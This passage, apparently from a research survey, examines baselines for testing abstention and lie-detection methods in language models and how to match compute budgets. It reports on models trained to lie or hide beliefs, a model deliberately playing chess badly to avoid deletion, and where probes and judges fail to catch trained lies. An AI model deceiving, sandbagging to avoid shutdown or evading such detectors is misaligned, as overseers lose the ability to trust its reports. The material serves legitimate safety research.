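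Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, but the effect varied by subject. With search, the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Claude on programming, though both increases could be due to chance. An average over subjects can therefore hide cases in which retrieval is a weak baseline.

The errors that remain with search are mostly claims that the cited source doesn't support. On research questions, search cut Claude's share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of unsupported claims fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model that finds the right paper but can't read it may still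 make up what it says.

A new mechanism is therefore more promising for checking claims against sources than for catching invented references, which search already handles well. An evaluator would need to report how many claims each system makes, because the hallucination rate, like selective risk, improves when a model makes fewer claims. Small differences between systems may also reflect errors by the judge, which agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about references but only 87.9% of those about content, in a sample of about 120 claims.

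### When the baseline should have tools

A tool-using agent is a fair baseline for the claim that people should use an abstention or honesty mechanism, provided the system they would otherwise use has tools. For example, someone choosing an assistant for medical questions can choose one that searches. If that assistant makes fewer errors and answers more questions than a model that is trained to abstain and does not search, the trained model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know is of little practical value to them.

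An agent with search is the wrong baseline for the claim that a model knows the limits of its own knowledge. The search can supply a missing fact, so a high score doesn't show whether the model knew it was missing. Fan and colleagues ran a suitable test without search, using 350 short questions about obscure or invented facts, artworks and papers. Models abstained more readily on the invented artworks and papers than on real but little-known ones. With a search tool, the models could have looked up many of the real ones, and the test would have measured their ability to search.

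It is also unreasonable to require retrieval where there are no documents to search, or where privacy rules or the lack of a connection prevent it. In those cases, the evaluator can still report the result with retrieval to show how much performance is lost without it.

Some mechanisms are meant to detect when a search is needed. Their simplest baselines are a system that never searches and one that always searches once, which correspond to always answering and always abstaining. Xie and colleagues' six models averaged 0.62 searches per question they handled correctly, although 0.36 would have been enough for the same result.

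When the mechanism and the baseline both have tools, they should have the same tools, document collection, search limit and ability to open full pages. Otherwise, the mechanism might win for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as being able to read PDFs when the baseline gets only search results. Matching the number of searches still doesn't match the compute, since an agent processes its earlier results again at every step.

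### Test answers on the web

A live search can also return pages that reproduce the benchmark's questions and answers. Retrieval is meant to find facts on ordinary web pages, but a copy of the benchmark gives the agent help that real users wouldn't get. Xie and colleagues suggest a milder possibility, that web search did best on accuracy because its results may contain the answers directly. They have since published their questions online, where later agents could find them.

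Leaked answers in search results bias the comparison differently depending on which systems can search. If only the baseline can search, leaked answers make the mechanism look worse than it is. If both systems can search, leaked answers remove errors that the mechanism could have caught, so a useful mechanism may show no effect. On unanswerable questions, a page that labels the question as a trick can make either system seem better at recognizing such questions than it is.

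The safest protection against leakage is a fixed collection of documents older than the benchmark. Comparing it with live search gives a rough check for leakage. In Xie and colleagues' test, searching the live web gave accuracy only 1.2 points higher than searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so leakage probably didn't explain much of the gain from search. Leakage could still have hidden some weakness in the web results.

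If the test has to use the live web, the evaluator can save every page the agent reads and search for long runs of words from the questions. Suppose an agent gets 850 of 1,000 questions right, and for 100 of the 1,000 it read a page that reproduced the question. If it got 98 of those 100 right, its accuracy on the other 900 is 752/900, or 83.6%, compared with 85% overall. The 100 questions may have been easier anyway, so blocking the pages and rerunning those questions is better than dropping them. Using new questions also avoids the problem for a while.

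Live search also lets agents answer questions that were unanswerable when the test was written. Nobody can name the winner of the 2030 World Cup today, but after the final, an agent that looks it up will be correct and still be scored as wrong under an old answer key. The evaluator has to recheck which questions are unanswerable each time the test runs.

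## Baselines for mechanisms aimed at lying

Search can supply a fact that a model lacks, but it may not help when the model has the fact and says something else. The other baselines against error have the same weakness. If a company instructs a model to hide the reason for a product recall, ten samples may all repeat the cover story, and a self-consistency filter would let it through. A verifier with good general knowledge would catch many lies because they are false, but it would also flag honest mistakes.

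A fact-checker can look like an excellent lie detector. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, of which 700 are true, 200 are honest mistakes and 100 are lies. A perfect fact-checker flags all 300 false statements, only a third of which are lies. Yet its AUROC for lies is 0.89, because it ranks every lie above the 700 true statements and ties them with the 200 mistakes. If there were 880 true statements, 20 honest mistakes and the same 100 lies, its AUROC would be 0.99. A high score is evidence of lie detection only if the test contains plenty of honest mistakes and the evaluator knows both what the model believed and what is true.

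### Establishing what the model believes

The usual check for lying, used in *The MASK Benchmark*, compares the model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its labels from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection with a similar rule. Liars' Bench labels a reply a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

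A contradiction between the two answers in this check doesn't prove a lie, because a model that plays a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs while it plays the part. The check also counts some statements as lies even though they deceive nobody. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives an example from Liars' Bench in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

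Beliefs are even harder to establish in model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim or learned the words as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

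The researchers therefore trained 13 new organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Some of these organisms assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, the researchers set tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb form can show the speaker's gender. Organisms trained from the older Qwen model acted on the belief in 60% of cases and those from the newer one in 78%, compared with 49% for an earlier organism from Liars' Bench.

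Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is circular. Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that someone can already detect in some way. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that the field's main bottleneck is designing tests with clear examples of strategic deception.

### Five simple controls

| Control | How to run it | What to compare with it |
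| --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty prompt | Instruct the model to be truthful | Methods that change what the model writes |
| Self-report | Ask the model whether it lied in its last message | Lie detectors |
| Third-person question | Show the model the same transcript as another AI's work and ask whether that AI lied | Lie detectors |
| Larger judge | Give the transcript to a more capable model and ask the same question | Lie detectors |
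| General honesty training | Fine-tune the model on honest answers about unrelated topics | Training methods, and detectors built from a fine-tuned model |

A judge can easily spot many lies if it reads the system prompt containing the instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues removed the system prompt from the transcripts they gave their judge, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* withholds it from its probes. If a detector gets the system prompt, its baselines should get it too.

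### Training a model to lie less

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which covers five settings, three of them with models trained to lie. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reports that the paper covers 32 model organisms. It also reports that fine-tuning on general honesty data, in which the model answers honestly despite prompts that encourage deception, raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding honesty prompts to the fine-tuned models raised it to 65%.

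The training data was unrelated to the test topics, so a developer could use the same recipe without knowing what a model was hiding. A new mechanism that raised honesty from 27% to 60% in these settings would do worse than this generic recipe, even though it would look impressive compared with the untouched models.

Some of the gain from honesty training may come from fine-tuning itself. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects but occasionally give true ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models, ten answers to each question together conveyed 26% of the reference facts before general honesty training and 73% afterwards.

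But training on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers with no special focus on honesty, also made the models more truthful, though less than the honesty data did. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may undo some of the censorship training, or that ordinary instruction data may itself promote honesty. When they kept the Alpaca instructions but trained on answers generated by DeepSeek, honesty scores fell. The effect of a "neutral" control can therefore depend on where its answers came from.

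Model organisms may be especially fragile. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning can erase the trained-in deception and give an illusion of success. Any test of honesty training on such models needs a second copy that gets the same amount of neutral training. If honesty training raises the honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and neutral training raises it to 40%, only 12 of the 25 points are evidence that the honesty data helped.

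Some training methods still do much better than simply asking the model. *Spilling the Beans*, another 2025 study in the same digest, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. In four tasks, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its hidden objective, while the original revealed none. In this method, the model answers a factual question, falsely half of the time, and then says truthfully whether it lied. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, found that the training also made the model commit more factual errors on similar questions, which an evaluation of confessions alone would miss. The errors probably increased because the model also learned from the false answers.

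It is less clear how much OpenAI's confession training improves on prompting the model to confess. The training has the model write a separate report on its own conduct after its main answer, and rewards the report for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* attributes most failed confessions to confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. The model also confessed fairly well before this training. If the untrained model rarely hides anything when asked to confess, a rise in the confession rate may come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty. A better test would use cases in which the untrained model gives a false report when asked to confess.

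### Asking whether the model lied

In Anthropic's study, asking a model to classify its own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which used an honesty-tuned model as the classifier, reached 0.88. This gain is useful because it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 18% to 12%, but the untuned model already achieved most of the improvement over guessing. Probes and several other elaborate methods did worse than the simple ones.

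The wording of the question can make this baseline strong or useless. Casademunt and colleagues tried two versions on the censored models. In one, the model judged its answer as if another model had written it. This worked almost as well as giving the answers to GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, which they treat as an upper bound. In the other, they asked the model directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements. Qwen3-32B then raised more false alarms, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported such statements more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

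On Qwen3-32B, probes did worse than the first version of the question. On the smaller model, they did about as well. Probes also need much less computation. Using an honesty-tuned copy as the classifier helped only with the smaller model. All these scores measure agreement with reference facts, not with each model's beliefs. The researchers left out answers on which their measures of truthfulness conflicted, which made the task easier for every method.

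Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also found that models of every size did better when the question was in the third person. They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character when someone asks about its own conduct. However, their basic self-report prompt allows only a single-letter answer, while the basic third-person prompt lets the model write out its reasons and give a score from 1 to 100, so some of the third-person advantage may come from the chance to reason. A cleaner comparison would change only "you" to "the AI".

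Self-report also needs a test on models that haven't been trained to have the faults they are asked about. Llama-3.3-70B, the base for many model organisms, falsely admitted to hidden goals and similar faults on 17–27% of yes-or-no questions before any such training. If a model organism built from it confesses 25% of the time, those confessions may not reflect what it was trained to do.

### Detectors on unfamiliar lies

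Hopkins and colleagues tested whether training could improve on these questions. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In these settings, a model might contradict a fact to protect an employer, agree with a user's mistake, give a false account of its reasoning, or play chess badly because it has been told it will be deleted if its rating gets too high. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B to answer "Did you lie?" on half of the lie types and tested it on the other half.

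The detector's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in its training data. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, which the researchers describe as barely better than the prompted baseline. The untuned model scored from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie type and the prompt, so the detector's lead depends heavily on the baseline's prompt. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone.

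More training didn't close the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more lie types didn't help. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters transferred well to deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. This suggests the detector learned what each setting looks like. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer. For example, if a star beside an option swayed its choice and it then gave a plausible reason from the question, it may have nothing to report when asked whether it lied.

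Cooney and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, from lies that a prompt requests to lies that training instils. They used these three detectors:

- The Apollo probe reads activations while the model writes its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads its activations at the yes-or-no reply.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and uses the probabilities of the replies.

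The table gives median AUROC and median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
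| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Results on prompted lies were encouraging, and across 31 models they improved with general ability. All three detectors did much worse on trained lies. To find out why, the researchers gave ordinary models the instructions used to create the model organisms that hide the user's gender. Even without fine-tuning, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were near chance, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its failure on the trained versions.

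A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read each model's reasoning and answer and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This comparison favours GPT-5.5 Pro because the researchers had already discarded every response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. Running it on the final answers alone would show how much its accuracy depends on the reasoning.

The two probes have the same median AUROC on trained lies, so the Did-You-Lie probe's lead comes mostly from its threshold. Each detector's threshold flagged 1% of ordinary responses to Alpaca questions. If the scores of lies and honest statements follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for an AUROC of 0.75 gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, while the Apollo probe's threshold was badly placed for the new statements.

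*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports results at two kinds of threshold. The first flags 1% of Alpaca responses, and the second flags 1%, 5% or 10% of the honest answers in the test setting. Results at the second kind show how well the detector could do if a developer had honest examples from the intended use.

Mistakes in setting the threshold can also make a published baseline look too strong. The 2025 paper on the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

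New probes also need older probes as baselines, trained on the same data where possible. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on role-play and cautions that the results mainly reflect their different training data. One of the eight was trained on only two replies, "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", so it is a very easy control to build. *The Geometry of Lies* includes a more demanding control, a probe trained on 3,285 of the tested Llama model's own responses, with labels checked against the model's beliefs.

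Averages over lie types can also hide differences in which types were tested on each model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* has data on all three held-out lie types for Llama, on two for each of two other models, and on one for Gemma. Comparing the models' averages would therefore mix differences between models with differences between lies.

### Noise in the labels

Even careful researchers have trouble deciding which statements in these datasets are lies. Hopkins and colleagues first labeled answers by comparing neutral and pressured responses, then had GPT-5 review the labels with the full background information, and about 25% of them changed. The share of unstable labels was highest, at 46%, in a setting that tests whether a model judges text differently when the text appears to be its own. Some models had changed their answers at random, and the original rule had counted changes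 in one direction as lies.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose half of the examples are lies, and a share ε of the labels in each half is wrong for reasons unrelated to the detector's score. If A is the AUROC against the true labels, then

measured AUROC = (1 − 2ε) × A + ε

A perfect detector has A = 1, so its measured AUROC is 1 − ε. If all of GPT-5's changes were right, even a perfect detector would have scored about 0.75 against the original labels.

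The reviewed labels contain errors too. One of the researchers labelled 65 examples by hand, and the published agreement rates imply that GPT-5 matched 53 of them (about 82%). These examples didn't include the setting with 46% instability. If 18% of the labels were wrong at random, no detector could reliably score above about 0.82, but the fine-tuned detector reached 0.95 and prompted Qwen3-235B reached 0.99.

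The sample is small and some of the human labels may be wrong, but another plausible explanation is that GPT-5's errors follow a pattern other models can reproduce. Some of the prompts for Qwen3-235B contained the same definitions of lying that GPT-5 used. When a prompted judge is scored against labels from another prompted judge, the score may partly measure how well the two agree about what to call a lie. Comparing probes and judges on a few hundred examples with careful human labels would help check this.

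### A small judge against probes

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. The suspect models had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and entries could use a trusted judge with only 9 billion. EleutherAI led for most of the month and finished just behind another team on the public leaderboard. Averaging its published AUROCs over the three suspect model families gives these results on the contest's two validation sets:

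| Detector | Iris | Notus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers' judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' self-evaluation baseline | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Organisers' average-activation probe | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Organisers' Did-You-Lie probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI's judge | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's judge with access to the suspect model | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organisers' judge had almost solved Iris, so the set was hardly useful for distinguishing a good new detector from a simple one. On Notus the judge was close to chance, but EleutherAI raised the score to 0.88 within the same limit on the judge's size. In EleutherAI's method, the judge answers the question before seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a plain list of claims and decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped the second time.

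An evaluator who tried only the first judge would have badly underestimated this baseline. However, EleutherAI also built about 290 detector modules and tuned its method on the leaderboard, so the method's scores probably overstate how well it would do on new data.

Access to the suspect's internals added only about 0.02. The method that used this access mostly asked the suspect to assess its own conversation in the third person, and it ran its one activation probe only when a transcript contained tool use and no claim that the judge could check. EleutherAI later tested five probes on a wider collection of 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset, but on at least one other it gave honest statements higher lie scores than lies.

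The judge also succeeds partly because it is largely a fact-checker, since its instructions count a reply as deceptive if any claim in it is false. Many of the lies in the contest's development data were statements such as "Fiji is not a country; it is a brand of bottled water", which a fact-checker can catch without any evidence of what the model believes.

EleutherAI tested how well judges can detect lies when the reply itself gives no evidence. It chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma-3-27B always answered correctly in five tries and 60 that it always got wrong. It then paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know. This reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. Three judges still achieved AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

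The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. Whether the 9-billion-parameter judge could itself answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions that were alike in whether the judge could answer them, the judges' scores no longer separated lies from honest replies by more than chance could explain. Replacing every reply with a fixed sentence is therefore a good control for any detector. If the score barely changes, the detector is estimating which questions the suspect can answer and using little information from the replies.

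### Whether a larger judge is a baseline or an upper bound

The contest also gave an informal measure of what a stronger judge can do. In the first week, one team scored a balanced accuracy of 0.90 without reading any internals, beating every entry that did read them. EleutherAI scored 0.71 that week. The organisers later disqualified the team because its judge was stronger than the rules allowed. EleutherAI's final method reached 0.83 with the permitted judge.

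Someone auditing a small or medium-sized model today can probably use a larger model as a judge, which makes it an ordinary baseline. A probe that performs worse than the larger judge needs another advantage, such as speed or privacy. The same applies to a fine-tuned detector like the one Hopkins and colleagues built. A fair test would run the detector and the larger judge on the same transcripts, because some models' lies may be easier to spot than others'.

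Comparison with a larger judge is less decisive when the purpose is to oversee the most capable models. No stronger model is available to judge them, and an equally strong judge may share their faults. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that methods limited to a model's text have structural weaknesses and that methods based on its internals are more promising. That argument isn't refuted when a white-box method loses to a larger judge. A better baseline is a trusted judge weaker than the model it judges, as in Aletheia's Quest, with the larger judge as a reference for how much evidence of lying the text contains.

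The larger judge is a reference rather than a strict upper bound, because a detector may find evidence in the activations that never appears in the text. GPT-4.1-mini isn't an upper bound in the censorship study either. It shows roughly how well a model of similar ability does without censorship, and a better-informed model might do better. To get closer to an upper bound, an evaluator can give the judge the suspect's neutral answers to the same questions, so the judge doesn't have to guess what the suspect believes.

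The choice of lies to test matters more as judges improve. A judge that knows more facts will catch more false statements about capitals and chemical elements, but it can't use general knowledge to determine whether a model has privately concluded that the user is a woman. Claims about a model's internals are most convincing when tested on lies about such private conclusions, with the written reasoning hidden from every detector.

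## Making compute budgets comparable

A larger judge may catch more lies than a probe, and a search agent may make fewer errors than a model trained to abstain, but the judge and the agent also use far more computation. The mechanism being tested can have the same unfair advantage over its baselines. Hintsanen's composite system made about 22 model calls per question, while its strongest baseline made one. An evaluator has to decide which resources matter, measure them for both systems, and know what a comparison can still show when the budgets differ.

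### Six resources and four kinds of baseline

The most detailed method for this is *PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), published in November 2026. It deals with multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a language model, or several different models, read each other's work before the system answers. It counts six resources:

- Reasoning tokens, which a model writes as working before its answer.
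- Total tokens, meaning everything the system reads and writes across all its calls.
- Money.
- Latency, the time the system takes to respond.
- Independent samples.
- Calls to tools, such as search engines, code runners and external verifiers.

The method never adds different resources together, because any total depends on how much weight each one gets. The Tokens Per Correctness measure that Xie and colleagues used has this problem, since a more realistic weight for searches would make a search system's total several times larger.

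*PACE* also sorts baselines into four kinds:

| Baseline | What it does | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single greedy pass | Answers once, picking the likeliest token at each step | Whether extra computation alone would explain the gain |
| Sampled | Draws several independent answers and usually takes a vote | Whether it spent as much as the mechanism |
| Resource-matched | Works under the same limit on a stated resource | Whether other resources also matched |
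| Full cost curve | Runs at many budgets, to show how performance grows with spending | Whether resources not on the curve also matched |

The categories describe what a comparison controlled, so a comparison in a later row isn't always a harder test. For example, a matched limit of 100 reasoning tokens may give both systems too few tokens to reason adequately.

### What unequal budgets can still show

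A baseline and a mechanism can rarely be matched exactly on all six resources, but many conclusions don't require an exact match. If the baseline does as well as the mechanism while using no more of any resource, the mechanism has no advantage over simple systems at its own budget. A better result counts in the mechanism's favor only when the baseline used at least as much of each resource.

These are results about accuracy in multi-agent systems, but the logic carries over to abstention if selective risk at equal coverage replaces accuracy:

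| Result at equal coverage | Baseline spent less | Baseline spent the same | Baseline spent more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline's risk is equal or lower | No gain | No gain | Undecided |
| Mechanism's risk is lower | Undecided | Gain over this baseline | Gain over this baseline |

If the result is undecided, the evaluator should rerun the comparison with a different compute budget for the baseline. A baseline that lost while using less compute than the mechanism should get more samples or longer reasoning, and one that won while using more compute should get a smaller budget. Either change can alter the baseline's coverage, so the evaluator should also set its threshold again.

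Beating one baseline doesn't show that the mechanism beats every simple system with the same budget, because a better prompt or a different way of scoring agreement might match it. The evaluator should also choose which resources to match before seeing the results, since a mechanism may look better than the baseline when tokens are matched and worse when latency is matched.

Compute should be averaged over every question asked, including those the system declines, because a filter that draws ten samples and then abstains has still used the compute to generate all ten.

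### What happened to the gains of multi-agent systems

*PACE* applied this rule to the published results of nine studies, which covered 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies reported both a single greedy pass and a sampled baseline. In their paired comparisons, the multi-agent system beat the greedy pass 123 times, but 53 of those leads disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the greedy pass had been clearly larger than sampling noise, so many were weak even before the baseline changed.

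Of the 516 configurations, the rule excluded a gain in 356, credited one in 51 and left 109 undecided. Sampled or resource-matched baselines were on average 4.2 points more accurate than the multi-agent systems. This average isn't an estimate for the whole field, because the audit's nine studies weren't chosen at random and six were themselves sceptical audits. One method in the collection was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

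The clearest example comes from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*. They had five copies of a small model answer each question, read each other's answers, revise their own over several rounds, and finally vote. Their baseline took a vote on the five opening answers and skipped the debate. *PACE* averages the results over seven tests and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| System | Accuracy |
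| --- | --- |
| One run | 67.0% |
| Vote on five opening answers | 74.7% |
| Debate, two rounds after the opening answers | 71.5% |

Compared with one run, the vote adds almost 8 points, while debate seems to add 4.5. The vote must also take less compute than the debate because it uses only the debate's first step.

The average exaggerates how much debate hurts. More than two-thirds of voting's lead over debate comes from one test of simple arithmetic, where Qwen got 99% right with voting and 76% with debate. Without that test, the lead falls from 3.1 points to 1.2. Voting did at least as well as debate on 8 of the 14 combinations of model and test, so under the rule debate gave no gain there. On the other six, debate did better but also used more compute, so the result is undecided.

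Choi and colleagues explain why debate might add so little. In their mathematical model, each copy moves towards the answers it reads, in proportion to how common they are. On average, copies abandon the right answer as often as they adopt it, so the expected support for it stays the same from round to round. The opening vote already provides the benefit of having five answers. Real models needn't behave this way, and the researchers improved debate by giving right answers more influence than wrong ones.

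### Counting the tokens in a debate

To credit a debate with a gain, an evaluator needs to know how many independent samples the same tokens would buy. *PACE* gives a formula for K agents that write in T rounds, counting the opening answers as the first round:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term counts the KT answers, each of which takes as much compute as one sample because the agent reads the question and writes a response. The second term counts the extra reading. In each of the T − 1 later rounds, each of the K agents reads K − 1 messages from the others. A message has no prompt attached, so reading it takes only a fraction r of the compute for a sample, where r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of prompt and answer.

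With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, a debate uses as much compute as 20 samples, with 5 × 2 = 10 for the answers and 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 10 for the reading. A vote among five samples matches the number of agents but uses only a quarter of the tokens. Choi and colleagues start counting rounds after the opening answers, so their two-round debate has T = 3 in this formula. If r were also 0.5, it would use at least as much compute as 35 samples.

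The formula assumes that agents read only the previous round. If they re-read the whole discussion each round, the total amount they read grows with the square of the number of rounds.

*PACE* also includes a new experiment with measured tokens. Llama-3.1-8B answered 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions:

| System | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single greedy pass | 1,172 | 40.8% |
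| Vote among 16 samples | 13,982 | 58.1% |
| Debate, five agents and three rounds | 19,571 | 56.7% |

The debate is 16 points better than the single pass but slightly worse than a vote that used 29% fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference between the debate and the vote runs from 6.5 points in the vote's favour to 3.5 in the debate's, so the debate could still have a small advantage.

In the same experiment, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions at the end of the debate, while five independent samples did so for only 2.4%. A filter that answers only when all five agree would therefore let through almost seven times as many wrong answers after a debate. It would probably also answer more questions, so the gap in risk at equal coverage may be smaller. Still, two systems with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how reliably agreement indicates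 a correct answer, so an abstention method that uses discussion should have to beat agreement among independent samples.

### The cost of one question

The following invented example compares four simpler systems on a question with a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer.

The plain model reads 200 tokens and writes 300, for a total of 500. Ten samples use 5,000 tokens. Many providers can store a processed prompt and reuse it. If the prompt counts only once, the ten samples use 200 + 3,000 = 3,200 tokens. A verifier reads the question and the answer (500 tokens) and writes a 200-token check, so answering and verifying use 500 + 700 = 1,200 tokens.

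An agent uses more compute because it processes its earlier context again at every step. Suppose it makes four searches, each with a 100-token query that returns 1,000 tokens of text. Its five calls process 200, 1,300, 2,400, 3,500 and 4,600 input tokens, or 12,000 in total. The queries add 400 tokens and the answer adds 300, for a total of 12,700.

To convert these into money and time, suppose that a million input tokens cost $1, a million output tokens cost $5 and a thousand searches cost $5. The model writes 50 tokens per second, each search takes one second, samples run in parallel, and reading time is negligible:

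| System | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total tokens | Cost of 1,000 questions | Waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model | 200 | 300 | 500 | $1.70 | 6 s |
| Ten samples | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | $17.00 | 6 s |
| Ten samples, prompt counted once | 200 | 3,000 | 3,200 | $15.20 | 6 s |
| Answer and verifier | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | $3.20 | 10 s |
| Agent with four searches | 12,000 | 700 | 12,700 | $35.50 | 18 s |

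The $20 in search fees makes up more than half of the agent's cost. With a free search index, the agent would cost $15.50, less than the cost of ten samples at full price, although it uses 2.5 times as many tokens. This is because almost all of its tokens are input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens in this example.

Evaluators have to count tokens the same way for both systems. If they count every token each time a model reads it, the agent uses 2.5 times as many tokens as ten samples. If they count repeated context once for both, the agent uses 4,900 tokens and the samples use 3,200, a ratio of 1.5. If they count the prompt once for the samples but every time for the agent, the ratio is 4.0. *PACE* recommends recording cached and uncached tokens separately so that readers can recalculate the totals.

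Now suppose the mechanism is the answer with a verifier, and its risk is 10% when it answers 60% of the questions. The directional rule gives these verdicts on total tokens:

| Baseline | Tokens | Risk at 60% coverage | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model with a confidence threshold | 500 | 11% | Undecided |
| Three samples with an agreement filter | 1,500 | 11% | Gain over this baseline |
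| Ten samples with an agreement filter | 5,000 | 9% | Undecided |
| Agent with a confidence threshold | 12,700 | 6% | Undecided |

If the plain model had also reached 10%, that would have ruled out a gain from the verifier, and the evaluator could have stopped there. The three-sample filter uses slightly more compute than the verifier system and does worse, so the improvement can be credited to the verifier. With so few samples, the filter would need token probabilities to break ties and match the coverage. The ten-sample filter and the agent have lower risk, but they used over four and ten times as much compute, respectively, so they don't show that the verifier is a poor use of 1,200 tokens. Someone who has enough compute to run the agent may still prefer it.

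The conclusion about three samples also holds for money, since they cost $5.10 per 1,000 questions and the verifier system costs $3.20. It doesn't hold for latency, because the samples take 6 seconds and the verifier system takes 10. A fair baseline on latency would let the model reason for another 4 seconds.

If the agent is the mechanism being tested, the sampled baseline needs 26 samples to match its token use or 21 to match its cost. Papers usually use ten samples, which is too few to credit the agent with a gain at equal token use or equal cost.

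### Equal reasoning budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including a debate, a chain of workers on successive steps, and a group with different roles. They matched only the reasoning tokens, giving each system the same limit, which the multi-agent designs had to divide among their agents. They tested four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) on questions from two datasets that require several linked facts.

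Average accuracy across the eight combinations of model and dataset was:

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Best multi-agent design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The single agent did at least as well at every limit except the lowest, 100 tokens, which the researchers discount as too few for useful reasoning. Another possible explanation for the exception is that messages between agents didn't count as reasoning tokens, so a multi-agent system could do some of its reasoning in them.

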